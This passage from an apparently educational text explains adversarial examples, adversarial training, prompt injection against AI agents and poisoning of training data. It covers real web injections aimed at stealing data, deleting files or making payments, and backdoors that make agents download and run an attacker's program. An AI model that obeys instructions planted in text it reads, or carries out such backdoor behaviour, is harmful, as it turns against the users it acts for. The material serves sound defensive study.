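$$R^{\text{adv}}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell(f(X+\delta), Y)\Big].$$

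It is the average loss over inputs drawn from the training distribution when each input receives the permitted change $\delta$ that raises its loss the most. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change. Since the attacker may leave an input unchanged, it is never lower than the ordinary risk $R_P(f)$.

Even this worst-case loss is an average over starting points. Suppose a damaging change exists for 40% of photographs. An attacker limited to one particular photograph will fail more often than not. But if an attacker can start from any of ten unrelated photographs, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or more than 99%. A spammer can write any message they like, so they are much closer to the second attacker.

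### Many small changes in one direction

In a linear model, tiny changes to many input features can add up. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then picks a class by whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds 0.01 to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every feature with a negative one. Each change raises the score by $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, so all 1,000 changes together raise it by 1.0.

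Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each one, the average effect on the score is zero and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. A shift of 1.0 is more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so a developer could test with random noise for years without seeing one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that an aligned change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features, $m$ is the average size of the weights and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to each feature. When the weights are of similar size, a random change typically moves the score by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so an aligned change moves it about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far.

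The effect of a push of 1.0 depends on how much scores ordinarily vary. If each feature of an ordinary input varies independently by about 1, scores vary by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3$, and the attack only flips inputs that were already fairly close to the threshold. With a million features, the ordinary spread is about 100 but the aligned push is 1,000, which is enough to flip nearly every input. Real features are correlated, which makes the ordinary spread larger, but the calculation suggests why inputs with very many features, such as images, are so vulnerable to these attacks.

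The earlier spam filter is also a linear model if one takes logarithms, because the logarithms of the word scores it multiplies add up. "Prize" contributes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ towards spam, and "meeting" and "agenda" contribute $\ln \tfrac{1}{10} \approx -2.3$ each. A spammer who picks innocent words is making an aligned change, whereas padding with random words is a random change, which helps explain why it hardly ever worked for Graham-Cumming.

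Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned change on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error rate rose to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight for each feature, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others. Close to a particular input $x$, however, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function:

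$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to feature $i$. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and it takes the place of the weights. Under the approximation, the most damaging change moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which the loss rises. Developers already use gradients to train networks, and the same calculation gives the slopes for an input at little extra cost, which is why white-box attacks are cheap.

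Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the inputs they altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training with random noise hardly helped. Two networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered inputs. The linear calculation predicts this, since noise almost never points in the direction that an attacker would choose.

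The success of the attack doesn't prove that the linear explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of pieces that are each exactly linear. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the networks were more non-linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation, but it refutes only the strict version of the explanation. A function can cross many linear pieces and still increase along most of them, so the gradient may give the attacker a useful direction even where the loss is far from linear.

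Any explanation must also account for why separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that similar training leads different models to similar, roughly linear behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues mention that models may instead rely on features that predict the answer well but that people don't perceive. Adversarial inputs would then exploit something similar to the shortcuts discussed earlier, except that an imperceptible pattern in an image may keep working for ordinary users indefinitely and fail only when someone tampers with it. Neither a held-out test nor a long record of successful use would therefore expose the model's reliance on that pattern.

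### What adversarial training does

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked inputs. In adversarial training, the developer looks for a permitted change that makes the current model do badly on each training example. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered examples, with their original correct answers. The adjusted model has different weak points, so the developer generates new attacks and repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

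$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell(f_\theta(X+\delta), Y)\Big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training, in which the loss on attacked examples made up half the training objective. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked digits, and also fell slightly on ordinary digits. When the network trained this way misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

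Adversarial training is limited by how well it searches for damaging changes to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. To check whether this search was missing more damaging changes, they ran it from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image, and the losses it reached were all very similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging changes might exist. Their hardened models correctly classified 89% of attacked handwritten digits and 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

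If a model's true worst-case loss is low, no permitted change can do much harm on average, including changes nobody has thought of yet. This is a much better guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. But it covers only the changes in $S$, and researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly. A search that misses the most damaging change makes a model look safer than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a standard set of stronger attacks, tried on more than 50 defended models, showed that their developers had often overstated robust accuracy by over ten percentage points.

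Hardening a model against attack also usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Among the hardened CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares, accuracy ranges from 27% to 64% on attacked images and from 82% to 94% on unaltered ones. Hardened models were substantially less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same design, although some matched an undefended model in one comparison that measured the size of changes differently. An operator who deploys a hardened model will therefore usually accept more everyday errors in exchange for fewer errors under attack, which is a poor trade if attacks are rare and easy to recover from.

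### Instructions that arrive as data

Attacks on language models require a different definition of what an attacker may change. An assistant built on a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it looks up as one stretch of text. So an email it is asked to summarize can contain a sentence that reads like an order. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from outside data, which makes prompt injection possible.

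The danger is greatest for agents, here meaning programs that let a language model act for the user by sending email, querying databases or making payments. He and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the developer's rules, the user's request or the model itself, but who controls some of the outside text that the agent reads and can write almost anything there. In the worst-case loss, $S$ now limits where the change goes but puts little limit on its size. The change also doesn't need to be imperceptible, since the user may never look at the page or the file.

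Refusing to act is a poor defence against injection attacks carried by outside text. Refusal works when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, because the user is the attacker. In an injection attack, the user has asked for something legitimate, so an agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious protects the user from the attacker but leaves the user's task undone. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email.

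### Prompt injection on the open web

Google looked for real cases of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of known injections. Most of the initial matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection, so a language model judged the intent of each match and whether it was out of place on the page, and people then reviewed the results.

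Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as a hidden request that an assistant change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI systems to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep them away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to get an assistant to delete the user's files. Google thought the file-deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published.

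The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to know how worrying this is, because Google reports the rise without the underlying counts, the search could only find familiar phrasing, and the archive leaves out most social media. The scan also counted attempts whether or not an agent obeyed them, so the figure supports the claim that more people are trying prompt injection but doesn't show how often they succeed.

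Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found attempts at financial fraud, including one that fully specified a payment for an agent to make. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organized tools. Forcepoint points out that the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A planted instruction can lead to a bad summary if the assistant only summarizes pages, but the same instruction could cost the user money if the assistant can make payments.

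### When a bigger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

Developers harden agents much as they harden image classifiers, by collecting successful attacks and training on them. Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) that agents trained on a larger collection were easier to hijack. The underlying study, by He and colleagues, compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two automated tools that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Both attacked the same undefended language models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%.

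The researchers then trained agents on each tool's successful attacks, using two methods. In one, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In the other, it learned to respond to a task containing an injection by copying the steps the original model had taken without one. They then tested the agents on 40 tasks from a different test collection, using three kinds of attack that were absent from training. The table gives the result of whichever attack worked best, and includes results for a third tool, PIPETTE, that He and colleagues built themselves.

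| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reward training, of 40 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying, of 40 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reward training, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying, of 40 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, as the news report said, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Only the gap between 11 and 19 is large, and with 40 tasks even that could be partly luck. As Zorz notes, the researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary agent would fall for an attack. The comparison is also between two training collections,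 so it gives no reason to think that an agent would be safer without such training.

The largest collection, PIPETTE's, gave the best result every time, so size was not the problem. He et al. blame a lack of variety. Rewarding a tool for each success encourages it to find one trick and reuse it across tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE instead groups attacks by how they divert the agent and adds a reward for a successful attack that the known techniques don't explain.

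To check this explanation, the researchers measured how well the techniques in each collection accounted for attacks that none of the tools had produced. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off early at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, PISmith's stagnated or declined, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. These results fit the explanation, but the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks, and another language model assigned the scores.

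Training agents to resist injection can make them less useful, just as similar training makes image classifiers less accurate. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before any training and only 15% after learning by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that completes so few tasks is hard to hijack partly because it is less able to carry out any instructions. A more elaborate method from He and colleagues, which also gives the agent feedback on individual words of its output, avoided this loss. In tests on three models, attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times hijacked agents trained this way on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Before the training, they had succeeded on 92.5% of tasks against the most vulnerable model. However, the attackers were small language models that had no instructions about this defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

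### Is an attack only an extreme distribution shift?

Adversarial inputs and accidental shift can both make a model that was sound on $P$ fail on inputs unlike its training data. But an attack is not just a severe distribution shift, and methods for handling shift do not necessarily make a model secure.

Attacks do make $Q$ differ from $P$, but calling that shift "extreme" is misleading, because an attack can be devastating while the distribution barely changes. Suppose a filter has an error rate of 0.1%, and one message in 100,000 is now an attack that always succeeds. The error rate rises to about 0.101%. No operator would notice that increase, yet the one message might do more harm than all the other errors combined.

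There is also a mathematical argument for the claim, and it is a good one. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all distributions that one can produce by drawing examples from $P$ and applying some permitted change to each input. Assuming that a most damaging change always exists,

$$R^{\text{adv}}_P(f) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(f).$$

No distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ gives a higher risk than the left-hand side, because the loss on each altered example is at most the maximum for that example. The distribution that applies the most damaging change to every input reaches this value, so the loss under attack is the ordinary risk under the worst nearby distribution. Adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst distribution in a chosen set and which Liu and colleagues describe as a standard approach to distribution shift.

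However, the equation holds for a fixed model $f$, and the worst distribution depends on the model. Suppose spammers can pad messages with office words or with family words. Office words fool the current filter, so all of last month's attacks used them. A second filter catches every message padded with office words, but family words fool it. The second filter looks perfect on last month's mail, so the operator switches to it. The spammers notice and switch to family words, and next month every attack gets through. If the problem were raffle mail instead, it would be sensible to choose the filter that did best on last month's messages, because raffle organizers don't change their wording in response to the filter.

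The usual remedies for accidental shift (collect recent data, measure the new error rate, retrain) assume that $Q$ stays roughly the same while the operator adjusts. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing inputs after seeing the model, or at least how it responds, and choosing again after each repair. Records of past attacks can help make a model resist those attacks, but they are weak evidence about how often it will fail next. The frequency of attacks also changes, since people attack more when they have more to gain.

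One could save the claim by replacing the fixed distribution with a rule $Q(f)$ that specifies which inputs each model $f$ will attract. This is mathematically valid, but it treats the problem as a game, as security researchers wanted all along, and no longer treats the attacker as an unusual source of data.

People who reject the claim often rely on a different point, that robustness to attacks does not carry over to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often brought little or no robustness to shifts from real variation in images. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, and only in some cases.

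More recent results show that resistance to one attack often doesn't carry over even to another attack. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 hardened models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. In the study by He and colleagues, two defences that did well on one collection of agent tasks let more attacks through on another. Hardening a model against one set of changes can leave it open to another set, so it can't be expected to help with raffle mail.

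But this evidence can't establish that attacks and shifts are different in kind, because robustness often fails to carry over between two natural shifts as well. The method mentioned earlier, for example, helped on standard images but hurt on satellite pictures. Such failures show that a developer has to test for each problem separately. Attacks differ from accidental shifts because an attacker adapts the inputs to the model.

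### People who adjust honestly to a rule

People other than attackers also change their inputs in response to a model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where an institution scores people who know its scoring rule. Each person can change their features, and does so when a better result is worth the effort or money it takes. The institution can anticipate these changes when it chooses the rule.

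Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 60, and applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points if that gets them a loan. Everyone who starts between 50 and 59 will now apply with a score of 60. If they gain the points by closing unused credit cards, they are no better able to repay. A score of 60 then indicates a riskier borrower than it did in the training data, which is concept shift. The lender can raise the cutoff to 70, which only applicants who start at 60 or above can reach. But those who start between 60 and 69 then have to close cards to get a loan they would have got under the old cutoff without doing anything.

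Now suppose applicants gain the points by paying off debts, and this makes them as likely to repay as anyone else with the same score. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of scores changes but the repayment rate at each score does not, and approving these applicants is correct. If the lender treated them as attackers and raised the required score, it would turn away good customers.

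In both versions the inputs depend on the model, as they do in an attack, yet nobody has to lie or want the lender to lose money. $Q$ responding to $f$ is enough to make old data a poor guide, even without an attacker. Whether someone is an attacker depends on whether they gain from the model being wrong. The borrower who pays off a debt doesn't gain from an error, but the one who closes a card might, even if they only followed advice from a newspaper.

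Some attacks are hardly adapted to the model at all. Many of the instructions that Google found were addressed to any AI system that happened to read the page, and their writers had not tuned them to a particular one. As long as that remains true, such text behaves much like an accidental shift, so a developer can collect a sample, train on it and expect the benefit to last. The claim that an attack is only a kind of shift is therefore close to correct for crude attackers, but becomes less so as they start to pay attention to what works.

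Google's scan also found a case that is hard to classify. Some site owners had written instructions asking AI systems to include relevant context in their summaries, so that readers would be better informed. Google counted these as benign because they didn't try to stop the summary or mislead anyone. But the technique is the same as in a malicious injection, since an agent that obeys follows instructions in text that its user only asked it to read. Google notes that such an instruction could easily become malicious if the site owner used it to add misinformation.

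## How poisoning of training data differs from failure at deployment

Poisoners tamper with a model before it is deployed, whereas the attackers in the previous section left the model unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those on training and those on a deployed model. They note that a poisoner may control some of the training examples, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Tampering with examples or labels is called data poisoning, and tampering directly with the parameters is called model poisoning. Model poisoning mostly threatens developers who train a model jointly with outsiders or download one trained by a stranger.

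### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

An availability attack degrades a model until it is unusable. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, had this aim. Researchers fed fake suspicious traffic to a program that wrote signatures for recognizing computer worms, and misled it with patterns they had made up. The SpamBayes poisoning described earlier followed in 2008.

Such an attack has to outweigh the clean data. Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages, of which 100 contain "meeting". To raise that share from 1% to 10%, a spammer needs to add 1,000 spam messages with the word. If the filter has learned from a million spam messages with the same starting share, the spammer needs 100,000. The share of poisoned data therefore suits this kind of damage as a measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses it to study general damage to language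 models, and finds that a model's sensitivity to a given share also depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

Developers can usually spot an availability attack because the model's accuracy drops sharply. One early defence adds each candidate example to the training set and rejects it if the resulting model performs worse.

Targeted poisoning changes the answers to a few chosen inputs and leaves other answers unchanged. Suppose a firm wants a filter to block messages from a rival, whose name occurs in 10 of 10,000 honest messages and in no spam. The firm sends 200 spam messages that mention the rival, and users report them. The name is now about 20 times as common in spam as in honest mail, so the filter blocks an otherwise neutral message from the rival. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the firm did not assign or change any labels. Makers of antivirus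 software face the same problem, because anyone can submit a file for others to label. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

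A spammer could plant a backdoor in the running example with a made-up word:

1. The spammer sends harmless newsletters containing the word, and recipients keep them, so that 200 of the 10,000 honest training messages contain it.
2. No spam contains the word yet. Suppose the filter treats a word it has never seen in spam as if it had occurred there once. Its frequency in spam relative to honest mail is then 1 to 200.
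3. The spammer adds the word to a message about a prize. The odds that it is spam fall from 20 to $20 \times \tfrac{1}{200} = 0.1$, or 10 to 1 in favour of honest mail.

Making the dataset larger doesn't help here. If both piles of mail grow a hundredfold but the spammer still sends only 200 newsletters, both frequencies shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays 1 to 200. Nobody else uses the word, so more clean mail doesn't correct what the filter has learned about it. Neural networks don't count words like this, but the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share when an attacker plants a backdoor.

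A held-out test doesn't help much either. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the data that a developer collects comes from the attacker's source $A$. The test set comes from the same collection, so it estimates

$$R_{\text{pool}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,R_P(f) + \alpha\,R_A(f).$$

$R_A(f)$ is close to zero once the backdoor works, because the test set has the attacker's labels and the model's predictions match them. $R_P(f)$ hardly changes, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger. For the same reason, even a perfectly clean test set would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The trigger causes errors on inputs that, like adversarial inputs, have almost no weight in an average over $P$.

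A backdoor is in effect a shortcut that someone planted. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The filter that relied on dates in email headers and the filter that relies on a made-up word have learned the same kind of rule, and only the history of their data differs.

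### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Spammers could easily add examples to a spam filter's training data. For a long time it was less clear how an outsider could add examples to the huge collections of web pages and images used to train modern models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. People who train on such a list download the images themselves, sometimes years after it was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what the downloader receives from it. Researchers checked the domains in ten datasets and priced those for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of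 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because domains had expired during the almost one year it took to compile the list.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. Even under strict rules for what counted as a download, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to a chosen wrong class 60% of the time, and flag a harmless image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

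The other method is to make a malicious edit to a Wikipedia page just before the page is copied. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the edit stays in the snapshot after the live page is corrected. From past edits and snapshots, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

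They found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

The obvious defence is for the publisher to record a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each image, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. The check stops the domain attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images collected in 2018 for another dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose more than 60% of the surviving images to exclude a few poisoned ones, or none. Hashes also don't protect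 against images that were already poisoned when the publisher hashed them.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Controlling 0.01% of a large language model's training data could mean controlling millions of pages. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, large models would be safer simply because they learn from more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether attackers need a fixed share.

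The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

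The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect it.

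The same pattern appeared when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In one experiment, poisoned examples taught a chatbot to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the attack worked.

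This is strong evidence that more data does not dilute a backdoor, at least for these behaviours. But producing gibberish and switching languages are simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the further training that turns a language model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading ones, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

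### From gibberish to harmful actions

*SilentCall* (2026) fills part of this gap by studying backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share of the data did not. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the run's random starting conditions. The number needed may therefore be roughly constant for a given behaviour but vary a lot between behaviours.

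Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from web text to a working agent. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. These documents associated a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer.

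They tried two triggers. One was an unusual string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, ordinary text that turns up without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
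|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

So a backdoor can survive clean training, and in this experiment larger models were more vulnerable. However, a low success rate per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of 8% would be enough over 32 attempts, since $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. That may still be sufficient for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

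At a share of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues also used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so comparing model sizes can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data.

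### Comparing the two routes

| | Poisoning | Failure at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A way into the training data, the labels or the model | For shift, none. For an attack, a way to put something in front of the model |
| Timing | Before or during training, including updates | After training |
| Persistence | As long as the altered parameters stay in use | As long as the attacks continue or the new conditions last |
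| Who is affected | Potentially anyone who uses the model or one built on it | Users of the system that receives the inputs |
| Evidence | Training data, if the developer kept them | Logs of inputs, if the operator kept them |
| Repair | Remove the poison and retrain, or try to train it out | New data, hardening, input filters or narrower permissions |

An attacker at deployment can adapt to the finished system, whereas a poisoner normally has to act before the model is trained. Someone who pads spam, for example, can study the filter and try again after each repair. Souly and colleagues point out that once the poisoner has acted, the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the defender has to find a few hundred documents among billions without knowing the trigger. In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the backdoor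 fetches a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker can still change what the program does long after training.

The evidence can disappear in either case. An operator who doesn't store inputs may never find the message that fooled a model. After poisoning, the web page may have been corrected while the training copy still contains the bad version, so checking the live site can't rule out poisoning. If the developer has kept the training data, a technique called poison forensics can trace a failure in use back to the training examples responsible.

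Poisoning is usually harder to repair than a failure at deployment. An operator can block a malicious email in minutes, but removing a backdoor by retraining a large model from scratch may cost as much as building the model did. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but its results vary widely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in an agent from 100% to 40% with one model and to 49% with a smaller one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor planted by one method kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A backdoor planted by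 a method designed for persistence kept nearly all of its effect at every model size.

There is also evidence that larger models can be more resistant to poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses posts on public discussion pages to make a model favour one answer over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ from those for the agents in the table because this attack changed answers to ordinary questions, which later training is likely to cover. Clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them is unlikely to correct the response to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since some backdoors fade too.

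Some defences guarantee that a model's answer will not change if the number of poisoned examples is small enough. In one such defence, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so $k$ poisoned examples can change at most $k$ votes. Each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by up to 2, so a lead of more than $2k$ votes is safe. For 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which would require more than 500 separately trained models. This is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models.

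### Would the model have failed with clean training data?

When a deployed model fails, an operator can distinguish poisoning from distribution shift or an adversarial input by asking whether a model trained on clean data would have failed on the same input. "Clean" here means the same data without the tampering. If clean data also included whatever was missing from the original data, the raffle mail would count as a case of poisoning.

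Training involves chance, so the question is best put in terms of probabilities. Let $D$ be the data that the developer used, $D'$ the same data without the poison, and $f_D$ and $f_{D'}$ models trained on them. For an input $x$, the contribution of the poison is

$$E(x) = \Pr[f_D(x)\text{ fails}] - \Pr[f_{D'}(x)\text{ fails}],$$

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. If the model trained on $D$ fails reliably and $E(x)$ is close to 1, poisoning caused the failure. If $E(x)$ is close to 0, the input would have caused trouble anyway. Values in between mean that the poison made an existing weakness worse.

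In the spam filter example, a spam message padded with "meeting" and "agenda" gets past the clean filter, so this is evasion. A legitimate message with the words "prize", "meeting" and "agenda" passes the clean filter but not the one trained on the reported junk, so the cause is poisoning. The clean filter also blocks the prize message with the made-up word, because it ignores a word that was not in its training data.

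Researchers can run this test because they control the training, but operators rarely can. They might instead try the input on a version of the model from before the suspected tampering, or on another supplier's model. Neither substitute is very reliable, because the older version may differ in other ways and the other supplier may have trained on the same poisoned pages. The test is still useful for deciding what the operator is looking for, but it needs care in three kinds of case.

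### Backdoors need both the poison and the trigger

By the counterfactual test, poisoning is the cause of backdoor failures, although backdoors seem to belong to both categories. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Hu and colleagues in effect ran the counterfactual test and found that clean models never issued the malicious command, even when the prompt contained the trigger.

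But the researchers also kept the poisoned models unchanged and removed the trigger from the prompts. The models then issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, so the failure depends on the trigger as much as on the poison. Although the test shows that the poison is a necessary cause, an operator who knows the trigger can also stop the attack by filtering inputs.

The claim that backdoors require control of test data now also needs qualification, because the trigger has to be in the input but the attacker doesn't have to put it there. In the experiment with file paths, the victim's own request contained the trigger. In such cases the attacker needs no access to the system after training, and an operator would find no suspicious message in the logs.

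### When today's input is tomorrow's training data

Many systems keep learning after release, so an attacker can poison them by using them. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and the company took it down within a day because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, somebody submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware and caused that whole family to be misclassified. All three systems gave outsiders some control over training. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires such control. The systems also let attackers see how the model responded before sending more.

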